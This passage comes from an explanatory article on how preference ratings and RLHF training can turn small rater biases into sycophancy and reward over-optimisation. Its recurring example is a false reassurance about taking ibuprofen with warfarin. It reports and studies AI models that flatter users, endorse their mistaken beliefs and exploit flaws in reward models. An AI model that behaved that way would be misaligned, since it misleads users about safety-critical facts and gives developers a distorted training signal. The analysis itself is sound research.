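Several checks point to warmth itself as the cause. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but length explained little of the difference. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold texts may have differed in more than warmth.

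The study used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, with no raters or preference pairs, so it can't show that rating answers for warmth causes the same errors. But it suggests how ratings could cause them. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to keep a relationship friendly. Warm language will therefore often appear alongside agreement in the text a model learns from, and training that strengthens one may strengthen the other. If so, even a rater who rewards warmth only in accurate answers could make the model slightly more agreeable.

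### A grieving user with a false belief

Suppose the user on warfarin writes: "My husband died on Sunday. My knee is terrible tonight. He always gave me ibuprofen for it and told me it was fine with my warfarin, so I'll take two." To correct her, the model has to contradict a man she has just lost. Three answers are possible, here with marks from 1 to 5:

- The soothing answer tells her that he clearly looked after her well, and that two tablets with food will be fine.
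- The cold answer tells her that this is false and that the combination can cause serious bleeding.
- The kind correction tells her how sorry it is for her loss, asks her not to take the ibuprofen because it could cause a serious bleed with warfarin, and suggests ringing a pharmacist tonight about something safer for her knee.

| Criterion | Soothing answer | Cold answer | Kind correction |
|---|---|---|---|
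| Safety | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Factuality | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tone | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Task completion | 4 | 3 | 4 |

With the companion chatbot's weights from earlier (10% for safety, 20% for factuality, 30% for tone and 40% for task completion), the kind correction gets 4.3, the soothing answer 3.4 and the cold answer 3.0. Even with tone weighted this heavily, a rater who has all three will pick a safe answer. But a rater who sees only the soothing and cold answers will pick the soothing one, and the reward model will learn to score reassurance above a warning. Sharma and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The Claude 2 reward model almost always scored flattery above a bare correction, but usually scored a correction with an explanation above flattery.

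Kindness and correction are harder to reconcile when a correction can no longer protect anyone. Suppose a man taking warfarin died of a bleed, and his widow, who had been giving him ibuprofen, writes, "At least I know the tablets had nothing to do with it." Neither she nor the model can know that. Agreeing with her would be false reassurance, but explaining unprompted how the two drugs interact might leave her blaming herself for his death.

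An answer could instead express sympathy without addressing the claim. It would lose marks for truthfulness under the rule about false premises that Ouyang and colleagues gave their raters. Sharma and colleagues would probably also count it as sycophantic, since one of their tests counted any answer that repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem without correcting it. Yet many doctors and friends would say nothing about the claim at that moment, and a rubric could reasonably allow this as long as the answer doesn't endorse the belief. If she asks directly whether the tablets could have contributed, or mentions giving them to someone else on warfarin, the answer has to be truthful. The experiments with warm models don't settle this case, because the sad users in them asked ordinary factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, and had no emotional stake in the answer.

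### Whether raters should judge tone at all

Lambert argues against treating style as superficial, which is a reason to keep tone in the rubric despite these results. He compares answers from open models before and after preference training. He finds that the later answers keep the same facts but put the definition first and add headings and numbered lists, which makes them easier to use. If people enjoy using a model more, he counts that as a real benefit, whatever its benchmark scores.

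Tone may also affect whether a correct answer does any good. A warning about bleeding doesn't help a user who stops reading after a brusque first line. Cheng and colleagues' results partly support this worry, since participants trusted the more honest model less and were less inclined to return to it. But warm and neutral honest replies had about the same effect on people's judgment, so a neutral tone didn't make the advice less persuasive. The participants had good reason to read the whole reply, though, because they were in an experiment. A tired user at home might stop early, and none of these studies measured how often people stop reading a cold answer.

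The evidence therefore supports changing how raters judge tone rather than no longer asking about it. A project could have raters choose between two versions of the same correct answer, one warmer or shorter than the other, and use separate pairs to teach the model what is true. If two warnings about ibuprofen are both correct, a rater who prefers the warmer one isn't approving false reassurance. Someone would have to check the versions first, because a language model asked to make a warning gentler may also weaken it.

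## Random error, shared bias and real disagreement

Raters often choose a different answer from the one the developers wanted, and a preference pair doesn't record why. **Random error** is as likely to favour one kind of answer as another. For example, a rater who knows that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin may click the wrong button at the end of a long session. **Shared bias** is a wrong tendency common to many raters, such as choosing the reassuring answer because it sounds confident. **Real disagreement** is a difference between raters who both understood the task and judged with care. Two pharmacists comparing two correct warnings may disagree because one prefers the shorter warning and the other prefers the one that suggests a safer painkiller.

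Collecting more ratings reduces random error, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a bias that raters share. If careful raters want different things, more ratings only give a more precise estimate of how many are on each side.

### How often raters agree

The usual check is to give two people the same pair of answers and count how often they choose the same one. The raters who labelled training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues had selected the crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety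 of their conversations, on the theory that people who write well also judge well.

Some of this agreement is luck, since two people who toss coins agree half the time. **Cohen's kappa** corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters choosing between two options would agree 50% of the time by chance, 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26.

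Fairly accurate raters can produce a kappa of only 0.46. If two raters are each right 84% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time. Two raters who are each right only 16% of the time also agree 73% of the time, because the sum is the same. Raters who make no mistakes have the same agreement rate if 84% of careful people prefer one answer and 16% prefer the other. We therefore can't distinguish these cases from the agreement rate alone.

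Newer datasets often use a weighted kappa, which counts large differences between ratings more heavily. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the square of the distance between two ratings. HelpSteer3's scale runs from −3, where the first answer is much better, to 3, where the second is much better. If one rater calls the first answer slightly better (−1) and another calls the second slightly better (1), they are 2 points apart and the penalty is 4. If they call those answers much better instead, they are 6 points apart and the penalty is 36. Raters can therefore disagree fairly often about which answer is slightly better and still have a high weighted kappa.

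Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 and 0.88 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but these figures come from filtered ratings. They collected three to five ratings per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those were more than 2 points apart. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used all the HelpSteer2 ratings, including the discarded ones, and got 0.39. They inferred preferences from separate helpfulness scores rather than direct choices, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

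Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, show how much filtering alone can raise measured agreement. They had 33 graduate students re-rate 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with two students rating each pair. When they removed the pairs on which the two students differed most, kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64, though removing the worst disagreements was bound to raise it somewhat.

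| Ratings | Who was compared | Same choice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Raters who supplied training data | 72.6% | 0.45* |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Other raters | 77.3% | 0.55* |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Researchers | 73% | 0.46* |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 0.26* |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Graduate students, who could also choose neither | 59% | 0.40 (weighted) |
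| HelpSteer2, all ratings | Contractors | – | 0.39 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer3, after filtering | Contractors | – | 0.89 (weighted) |

The kappas with an asterisk assume that chance agreement is 50%.

### Labels that flip at random

Suppose that 90% of raters, judging perfectly, would prefer the warning about ibuprofen to the reassurance. Now suppose that 20% of all labels flip at random. If p is the true share and f is the share of flipped labels, then

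observed share = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f

Here the observed share is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The warning still scores higher, but under the Bradley-Terry formula its lead falls from 2.2 points to about 1.05. With the KL penalty's β at 1, training would still favor the warning, but it would multiply the odds of the warning by 2.8 instead of 9.

Random errors don't change which answer is preferred overall as long as they flip fewer than half of the labels, but they make a weak preference harder to detect. Flipping 20% of the labels at random shrinks every lead over 50% to three-fifths of its size, so a 60% preference appears as 56%. Developers then need about 2.8 times as many ratings to establish a slight preference with the same confidence.

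Real mistakes are less evenly spread. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement than simple ones. If raters flip 10% of labels on easy questions and 40% on drug interactions, a true 90% preference appears as 82% on the easy questions but only 58% on the drug questions. The reward model then learns less from the drug questions, where mistakes are more dangerous.

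### A bias that most raters share

Now suppose that raters make no random mistakes but favor confident answers. The warning is better by 0.5 points, so 62% of unbiased raters would choose it. But the reassurance sounds more confident, which adds 0.8 points to its score. It now leads by 0.3 points, and the formula gives sigmoid(0.3) = 57%, so most raters choose the wrong answer.

With 100 ratings, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a 57% share could easily be chance. With 10,000 ratings, it is half a point. The reward model is then trained on very strong evidence that raters prefer the reassurance, with no sign in the data that they are wrong.

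A project that tracks only average accuracy might miss this problem and even conclude that its raters had improved. When the correct answer is also the confident one, the bonus raises the share of raters who choose correctly from 62% to 79%. If this is the case in two-thirds of the pairs, the biased raters choose correctly 67% of the time overall, which is more often than unbiased raters would. Confidence is a useful clue in such a dataset, and the bias does damage only in the pairs where the confident answer is wrong.

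Majority voting has the same weakness. If each of three raters is independently wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability 3e²(1 − e) + e³. The table shows the result when each rater is wrong 20% of the time by accident, and when a bias makes each wrong 60% of the time.

| Raters voting | Majority wrong, independent 20% error | Majority wrong, shared 60% error |
|---|---|---|
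| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 65% |
| 5 | 6% | 68% |
| 11 | 1% | 75% |

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a small test in which taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers also made mistakes, which limited how much voting could increase agreement. If everyone was right about 83% of the time and erred independently, the majority would have matched a researcher's choice about 78% of the time, so voting worked nearly as well as it could have. Leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement didn't help. Neither result rules out a bias that the raters and researchers shared.

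To counter a shared bias, a project has to change what raters know or see. It could give them a drug reference, send medical questions to a pharmacist, or show them two answers written in the same tone. Ten more raters with the same knowledge and the same three minutes will mostly make the same mistake.

### Why careful raters differ

Zhang and colleagues studied rater disagreement in two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four ratings each. Even after the researchers set aside pairs with only ties and slight preferences, raters disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because a pair can have several causes. The table leaves out disagreements over refusals.

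| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one example, a user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displays a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable readings of the request.

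Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes, with style or unclear prompts contributing to over 75% of cases. They may have undercounted mistakes. Three of the researchers sorted the disagreements by cause, and they agreed moderately with one another, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. Nearly every pair of answers differs in length or layout, so it's easy to blame style when one rater missed an error. Preferring a longer answer can also be a taste, if the rater wants more detail, or a bias that many raters share, if the rater wrongly assumes that a longer answer must be better researched.

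Reward model scores mostly don't reflect disagreement between raters. If developers keep only the majority's choice, a 3–2 split produces the same training pair as a 5–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 marks and measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed and 1.34 where different raters strongly preferred opposite answers. Training on every individual rating made the gaps smaller, but they were still similar for disputed and agreed pairs. A policy trained on such scores learns to give the kind of answer that one side prefers.

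This isn't always wrong, because an answer has to have some length. But the developers or the user should make the decision, rather than a narrow majority of contractors. In the case of the two pharmacists, the developers could decide that a warning should always name a safer painkiller, or let users choose how much detail they want.

Some apparent disagreement comes from unclear criteria. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Each may apply her reading consistently, so asking her the same question twice would not reveal the difference. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety ratings, had a similar problem. Its raters and researchers disagreed about whether an incorrect answer could count as harmless and how a model should handle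 subjects such as gun control. The researchers blamed their own criteria, which were too simple. Revising the criteria increased agreement by about 15%, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%.

Higher agreement with the researchers shows that raters had learned to apply the researchers' standard, which could itself be wrong. Discussion can also raise agreement without making judgments more accurate. In the study of summaries, researchers agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed, compared with about 80% of even the easiest comparisons they had not. Discussion may have helped them notice what they had missed, or the more persuasive researchers may simply have convinced their colleagues.

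### Raters who disagree with themselves

Raters can also contradict themselves. Dsouza and Kovatchev had their students mark answers one at a time and, on another occasion, choose between the same answers in pairs. A student's marks implied the same choice only 60% of the time. The sets of pairs that were ambiguous under each method overlapped by only about 25%. Much of the disagreement therefore depended on how the researchers asked the question, and Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choosing between answers gives better data than marking them separately. This weakens the case that Christiano and Lambert make for comparisons, although a study of 33 students on one course isn't conclusive.

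Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same problem in two existing datasets that use rating scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rate how harmful a prompt is. The typical PRISM rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on 56% of the near-identical pairs they rated. The typical PluriHarms rater did so on 37%. These rates depend on which pairs are counted. For PRISM as a whole, the paper gives 20% in one place and 55% in another.

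One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two differently worded requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and gave one 100 for harm and the other 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings aren't preferences. Some are **non-attitudes**, answers from people who have no opinion but have to respond. Others are **constructed preferences**, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Of 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave identical answers very different scores, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Non-attitudes act much like random error, but constructed preferences are more troublesome because they depend on the wording or order of the question. If every rater sees the same wording,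 their judgments may all be biased in the same direction.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher, on average, than the rest. They then simulated votes by drawing five raters at a time and calling a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

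An appendix gives the result as counts. 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half did. Those 28 changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts. If the researchers calculated the headline figure this way, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of verdicts.

The measure of consistency is also open to question. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a rater's scores varied across prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random groups of prompts she had rated. A rater who carefully distinguishes a worried question about self-harm from a request for methods will have a wide spread of scores, and so will count as inconsistent. Removing her would make the remaining ratings stricter and less discriminating.

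The researchers infer from the 13-point difference that inconsistent ratings are biased towards permissiveness. But random error could also look permissive on this kind of scale. If most prompts deserve a high harm rating, someone who answers at random will average about 50 and appear lenient. Someone who chose at random between two answers would favour neither.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They also found that raters did not divide neatly into good and bad. Age, politics, education and similar traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a project can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

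### Random clicks, sabotage and AI

Some raters don't do the job. One contractor told 404 Media that they ignored the results and chose at random, or picked the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training (Cox, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

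That is roughly right if many people rate each pair. If 10% of raters choose at random, a 90% preference appears as 86%, and if 10% always choose the worse answer, it appears as 81%. But many projects have only a few ratings per pair. Suppose three people vote, and two are careful raters who are right 80% of the time. If the third chooses at random, the majority is also right 80% of the time, no better than one careful rater. If the third always chooses the worse answer, the majority is right only 64% of the time, compared with 90% for three careful raters.

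Cox mainly describes contractors who broke the rules by using AI to do their ratings. One told him that people did it "all the time" and that many had lost their jobs for it. According to an internal document, the people who review raters' work should not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, or tell raters what made them suspicious. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and work that arrives very quickly. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, told him it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

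Raters who copy a model's choices do a different kind of damage from raters who click at random, because several may copy the same model. Suppose 60% of raters, judging for themselves, would choose an honest answer over a flattering one, and a popular chatbot always picks the flattering one. If 20% of raters copy that chatbot, the honest answer's share falls to 48% and it loses. If the same 20% chose at random instead, its share would be 58% and it would still win.

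AI use can also make the data look better, because two raters who consult the same chatbot will usually agree. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with each other more than people did. A project that dismisses raters for low agreement could therefore keep the people who use AI and dismiss a careful rater who disagrees with them.

No one knows how common this is among raters. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and a fourth who had worked for several AI companies, but the projects can include more than 10,000 people, according to an internal document. The best comparison is with people who take part in paid online studies. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found few submissions in which participants had used AI, but researchers routinely approved those they received. At least 61 of these submissions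 were to studies that had explicitly banned AI. Raters may be more tempted to use AI, since their work is repetitive and involves the kind of tool that could do it for them.

### Where noise estimates come from

Published estimates of how many preference labels are wrong vary widely. Pan and colleagues estimate 39% for HH-RLHF, the dataset Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and 48% for SHP, a set of preferences from online forums. Their estimates are much lower for HelpSteer, the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, at 3.6%, and for PKU-SafeRLHF, at 1.4%.

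Pan and colleagues checked these labels with a program rather than by hand. The program, Cleanlab, is open-source and compares each label with the prediction of a model trained on other examples from the same dataset. If the model confidently predicts a different label, Cleanlab flags the example. The "noise ratio" is the share of examples flagged, so it measures how often a model disagrees with the raters, and some of those disagreements may be the model's errors.

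The datasets also contain different kinds of labels. Pan and colleagues' method scores answers one at a time. They converted HelpSteer's helpfulness marks and PKU-SafeRLHF's harm severity marks into high or low. HH-RLHF has no marks, only choices between two answers. If they labelled each of its answers as chosen or rejected, the method would flag many correct choices, because a mediocre answer that beat a terrible one counts as chosen, while a good answer that lost to an excellent one counts as rejected. Part of the gap between 39% and 3.6% may therefore reflect the type of label rather than how careful the raters were.

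A different method gives a different figure for the same data. *RLTHF* (2025) describes flipping every label that a reward model contradicted, which came to 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries. Models trained on the flipped labels improved more than models trained on the originals, so the flips probably corrected more labels than they spoiled. But the 25% isn't necessarily an error rate, because the flips could have corrected 15% of the labels and spoiled another 10%. The 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers disagreed isn't an error rate either, since the researchers will sometimes have been the ones who were wrong.

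All these estimates are weakest at detecting shared bias. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, another dataset that Pan and colleagues tested, and Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. The estimated noise is still only 6%, presumably because a consistent bias is easy to predict. Noise-tolerant training methods can also miss shared bias if they treat labels that a model predicts poorly as errors. In the warfarin example, 57% of raters chose the confident reassurance, so a model trained on the raters' choices would learn to predict that answer. Any labels it flagged as errors would more likely come from the 43% who chose the warning.

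## How training enlarges a small error

In the warfarin example, 57% of raters chose the confident reassurance over the correct warning. A model trained on their choices may reassure users far more than 57% of the time, because training makes high-scoring answers more probable rather than copying the raters' split.

### From 57% of ratings to 95% of answers

If training reaches the best possible balance between a high score and a small KL penalty, the result is the formula that DPO rests on:

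probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives the reassurance and the warning equally often. A 57% majority for the reassurance corresponds to a lead of 0.3 points. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the reassurance by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, so the trained model gives the wrong answer 95% of the time. The table shows the results for other values of β and other starting models.

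| β | Odds of the reassurance multiplied by | Starts at 50% | Starts at 10% | Starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 99.8% | 98% | 80% |

When β is 1 and the starting odds are equal, the policy matches the raters' preference exactly. A smaller β makes the policy exaggerate that preference. How much it exaggerates depends on β relative to the size of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

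These figures assume that the policy can write only two answers, that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, and that training continues until it reaches the ideal balance. Real policies can phrase each answer in many ways, and the reward model will score some phrasings higher than others. Developers may also stop training well before that point. A larger β or a shorter run would weaken the optimisation and leave the first case between 50% and 95%.

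Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. If every reassurance scores slightly above every warning, the user sees a warning only when all N answers are warnings. If the policy is equally likely to write either and N is 4, that happens 6% of the time. The size of the lead makes no difference, so a majority of 50.1% would do as much harm as one of 57%.

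### Which habits grow

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exponential formula to work out when training makes a habit more common. The condition is that, among the starting model's answers, the habit has a positive covariance with exp(reward/β), which means that answers with the habit get more weight on average than answers without it.

For a user who states a false belief, suppose the starting model agrees with a probability of p and otherwise corrects the user. Let M be the average of exp(reward/β) over each kind of answer. Then

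change in the probability of agreeing = p × (1 − p) × (M for agreement − M for correction) / Z

In the warfarin example, this gives 0.5 × 0.5 × (20.1 − 1) / 10.5, or 45 percentage points, the rise from 50% to 95%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change nearly vanishes if the starting model is confident regardless of what the user believes, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. But p × (1 − p) has to be very close to zero, since a model in the table above that started at 1% still reached 17% with β at 0.1.

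Under weak optimisation, flattery becomes more common if its average score is higher than that of corrections. Under strong optimisation, the best-scoring answers of each kind matter more than the averages. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of flattering answers score 0 and the other 1%, which are unusually persuasive, score 2. With β at 1, training cuts flattery from 50% of answers to 28%. With β at 0.1, training favours the rare persuasive answers so strongly that flattery rises to more than 99%. Developers who compared only the average scores would expect flattery to fall in both cases.

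The researchers then trace the scores back to the ratings. Only pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects can create a gap between the average scores for agreement and correction. With enough data and a Bradley-Terry model that fits the raters, agreement gets the higher average score if the average log-odds of raters choosing it in these pairs are positive. A simple majority of choices is not enough. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. Yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

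Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor answers that endorse a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made endorsement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest.

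The second result is less surprising than it seems because reward scores determined both the grouping and the selection, although the answers used for grouping came from a different model. The 30% to 40% figure is more informative. It fits Sharma and colleagues' earlier finding that a reward model can reduce sycophancy overall and still reward it on many questions. The theory also applies to any other habit a program can detect in an answer, such as length or needless refusal.

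### Over-optimisation

Training can go wrong even if the ratings contain no errors. A reward model approximates what raters prefer, and a policy trained on its scores will drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation means training so hard on the score that it keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy scores better even on new prompts, but the score no longer measures what users want.

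To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a true score for a very large number of answers, which would be expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, optimised against the small models' scores, and checked the results against the gold scores.

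The small models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

best-of-N sampling: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse than ones picked at random. The researchers chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, then tested it up to N = 60,000.

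Larger reward models were less prone to over-optimisation. A larger policy gained less from optimisation against the reward model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's. When trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data brought higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. Training four times on the same data made no difference to the gold score, while training once on four times as much data improved it substantially.

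Gao and colleagues argue that random noise alone can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Half of any rise in the score is then real, so true quality improves more slowly than the score but never declines. The researchers attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any the reward model has seen. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

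In this experiment the raters could not be wrong, because the gold model defined the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that real ratings add another source of error, the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. The warfarin example contains only this error. Its reward model predicts the raters' choices perfectly, but the policy still gives a dangerous answer 95% of the time.

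A common check also misses biases that most raters share. Lambert describes how Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and scored it with both. If the two scores diverge, the policy is exploiting flaws specific to one reward model. But both halves came from the same pool of ratings, so a shared bias would raise both scores together.

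Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add b × d × log k to the gold score of reinforcement learning, if a and b stayed constant. Fresh ratings can correct the reward model's mistakes about what raters like, but they also leave any errors in the raters' own preferences uncorrected.

Later work largely confirms the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. Correcting for length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that best-of-N sampling still exploits an ordinary reward model as the KL divergence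 grows.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a rule for the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe as neatly. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K)

If this held exactly, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the achievable improvement by only 40%. Doubling the data would justify increasing K by about 0.7, and a much larger increase would risk over-optimisation.

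Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They selected or reweighted answers that a model had already written, and have not yet tested the rule on human preferences or by training a policy. The exact formula isn't settled, since a plain logarithm fitted the results for their smallest reward model about as well. Formulas in which improvement is proportional to M or its square root fitted far worse.

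### When the model supplies the next labels

Developers sometimes fine-tune a new model on answers written by an earlier one. If the earlier model gives the reassurance 95% of the time, its successor starts with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Another round of training on the same raters' choices multiplies those odds by 20 again, and the successor gives the reassurance 99.8% of the time.

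Better ratings would first have to undo the earlier training. If 57% of raters now chose the warning, the successor would only return to giving it 50% of the time. If about 65% of raters chose it, the successor would give it 95% of the time.

A model that grades answers can enlarge the error as well as pass it on. A reward model that scores the reassurance 0.3 points above the warning predicts that 43% of raters would prefer the warning. But if developers use it to label new pairs and record only which answer scored higher, every new label will mark the reassurance as better, and the disagreement will disappear from the data. A reward model trained on these unanimous labels fits them better as the gap between its two scores widens, so the gap can grow far beyond 0.3.

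Developers could keep the split at 57 to 43 by choosing each label at random with the predicted probability. Gao and colleagues tried random labels of this kind but found the results noisier, so they always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. That was reasonable in their experiment, where the gold score was true by definition. If the grader is biased, the same method turns its slight preference into a consistent one in the labels.

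Shapira and colleagues see their theory as support for supervision by explicit rules or models, which might not inherit raters' biases. Their argument is more convincing for rules than for models, because the language models Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favoured flattery more than people did. Lambert gives another example from 2024, when a 7-billion-parameter model appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test with an AI judge. The result did not hold up in real use, and AlpacaEval added a correction for length.

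None of these studies follows a rater's bias into a second generation of labels. The figures for the successor are calculated under the same idealised assumptions as before, and real development would also use other data, which could weaken the effect.

### Why random errors do less damage

The exponential formula exaggerates the lead of whichever answer is ahead, so it can also favour the correct answer. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of labels at random cut the warning's lead from 2.2 points to 1.05. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the trained policy is still about 36,000 times as likely to give the warning as the reassurance.

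This holds only if the reward model can detect what remains of the lead. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analysed DPO and similar methods with randomly flipped labels. It proved that a model's errors on new pairs can stay close to zero until almost half the labels are wrong, if there is enough data and the model's internal representations clearly separate the two kinds of example. If the two kinds are poorly separated, the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the share of flipped labels. With 40% of labels flipped, that is 25 times as much as with clean data.

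Im and Li checked this by training Llama 3.1 8B on statements about how an AI might behave. One set was about removing safety precautions, and the other was about "acausal trades", which are deals with agents the AI can't interact with. The model separated the trade examples more than three times as widely as the safety examples, and it stayed accurate on them at higher levels of noise. Its accuracy on the safety examples started to fall at a much lower noise level and then declined roughly steadily. Drug interactions may resemble the safety examples, since a false reassurance can differ from a true one in little more than the name of the drug.

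Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, flipped labels in two real preference datasets, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and the TL;DR summaries. GPT-5 then judged the trained model's answers against those of the same model before preference training. Each cell below lists the win rates at 0%, 20% and 40% added flips.

| Model and data | Reward model picks the best of 20 answers | DPO |
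|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, dialogues | 80.0% → 78.3% → 69.7% | 85.4% → 80.4% → 69.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, summaries | 79.4% → 76.4% → 69.1% | 72.2% → 64.6% → 56.1% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, dialogues | 63.4% → 55.5% → 43.9% | 75.4% → 68.2% → 58.2% |
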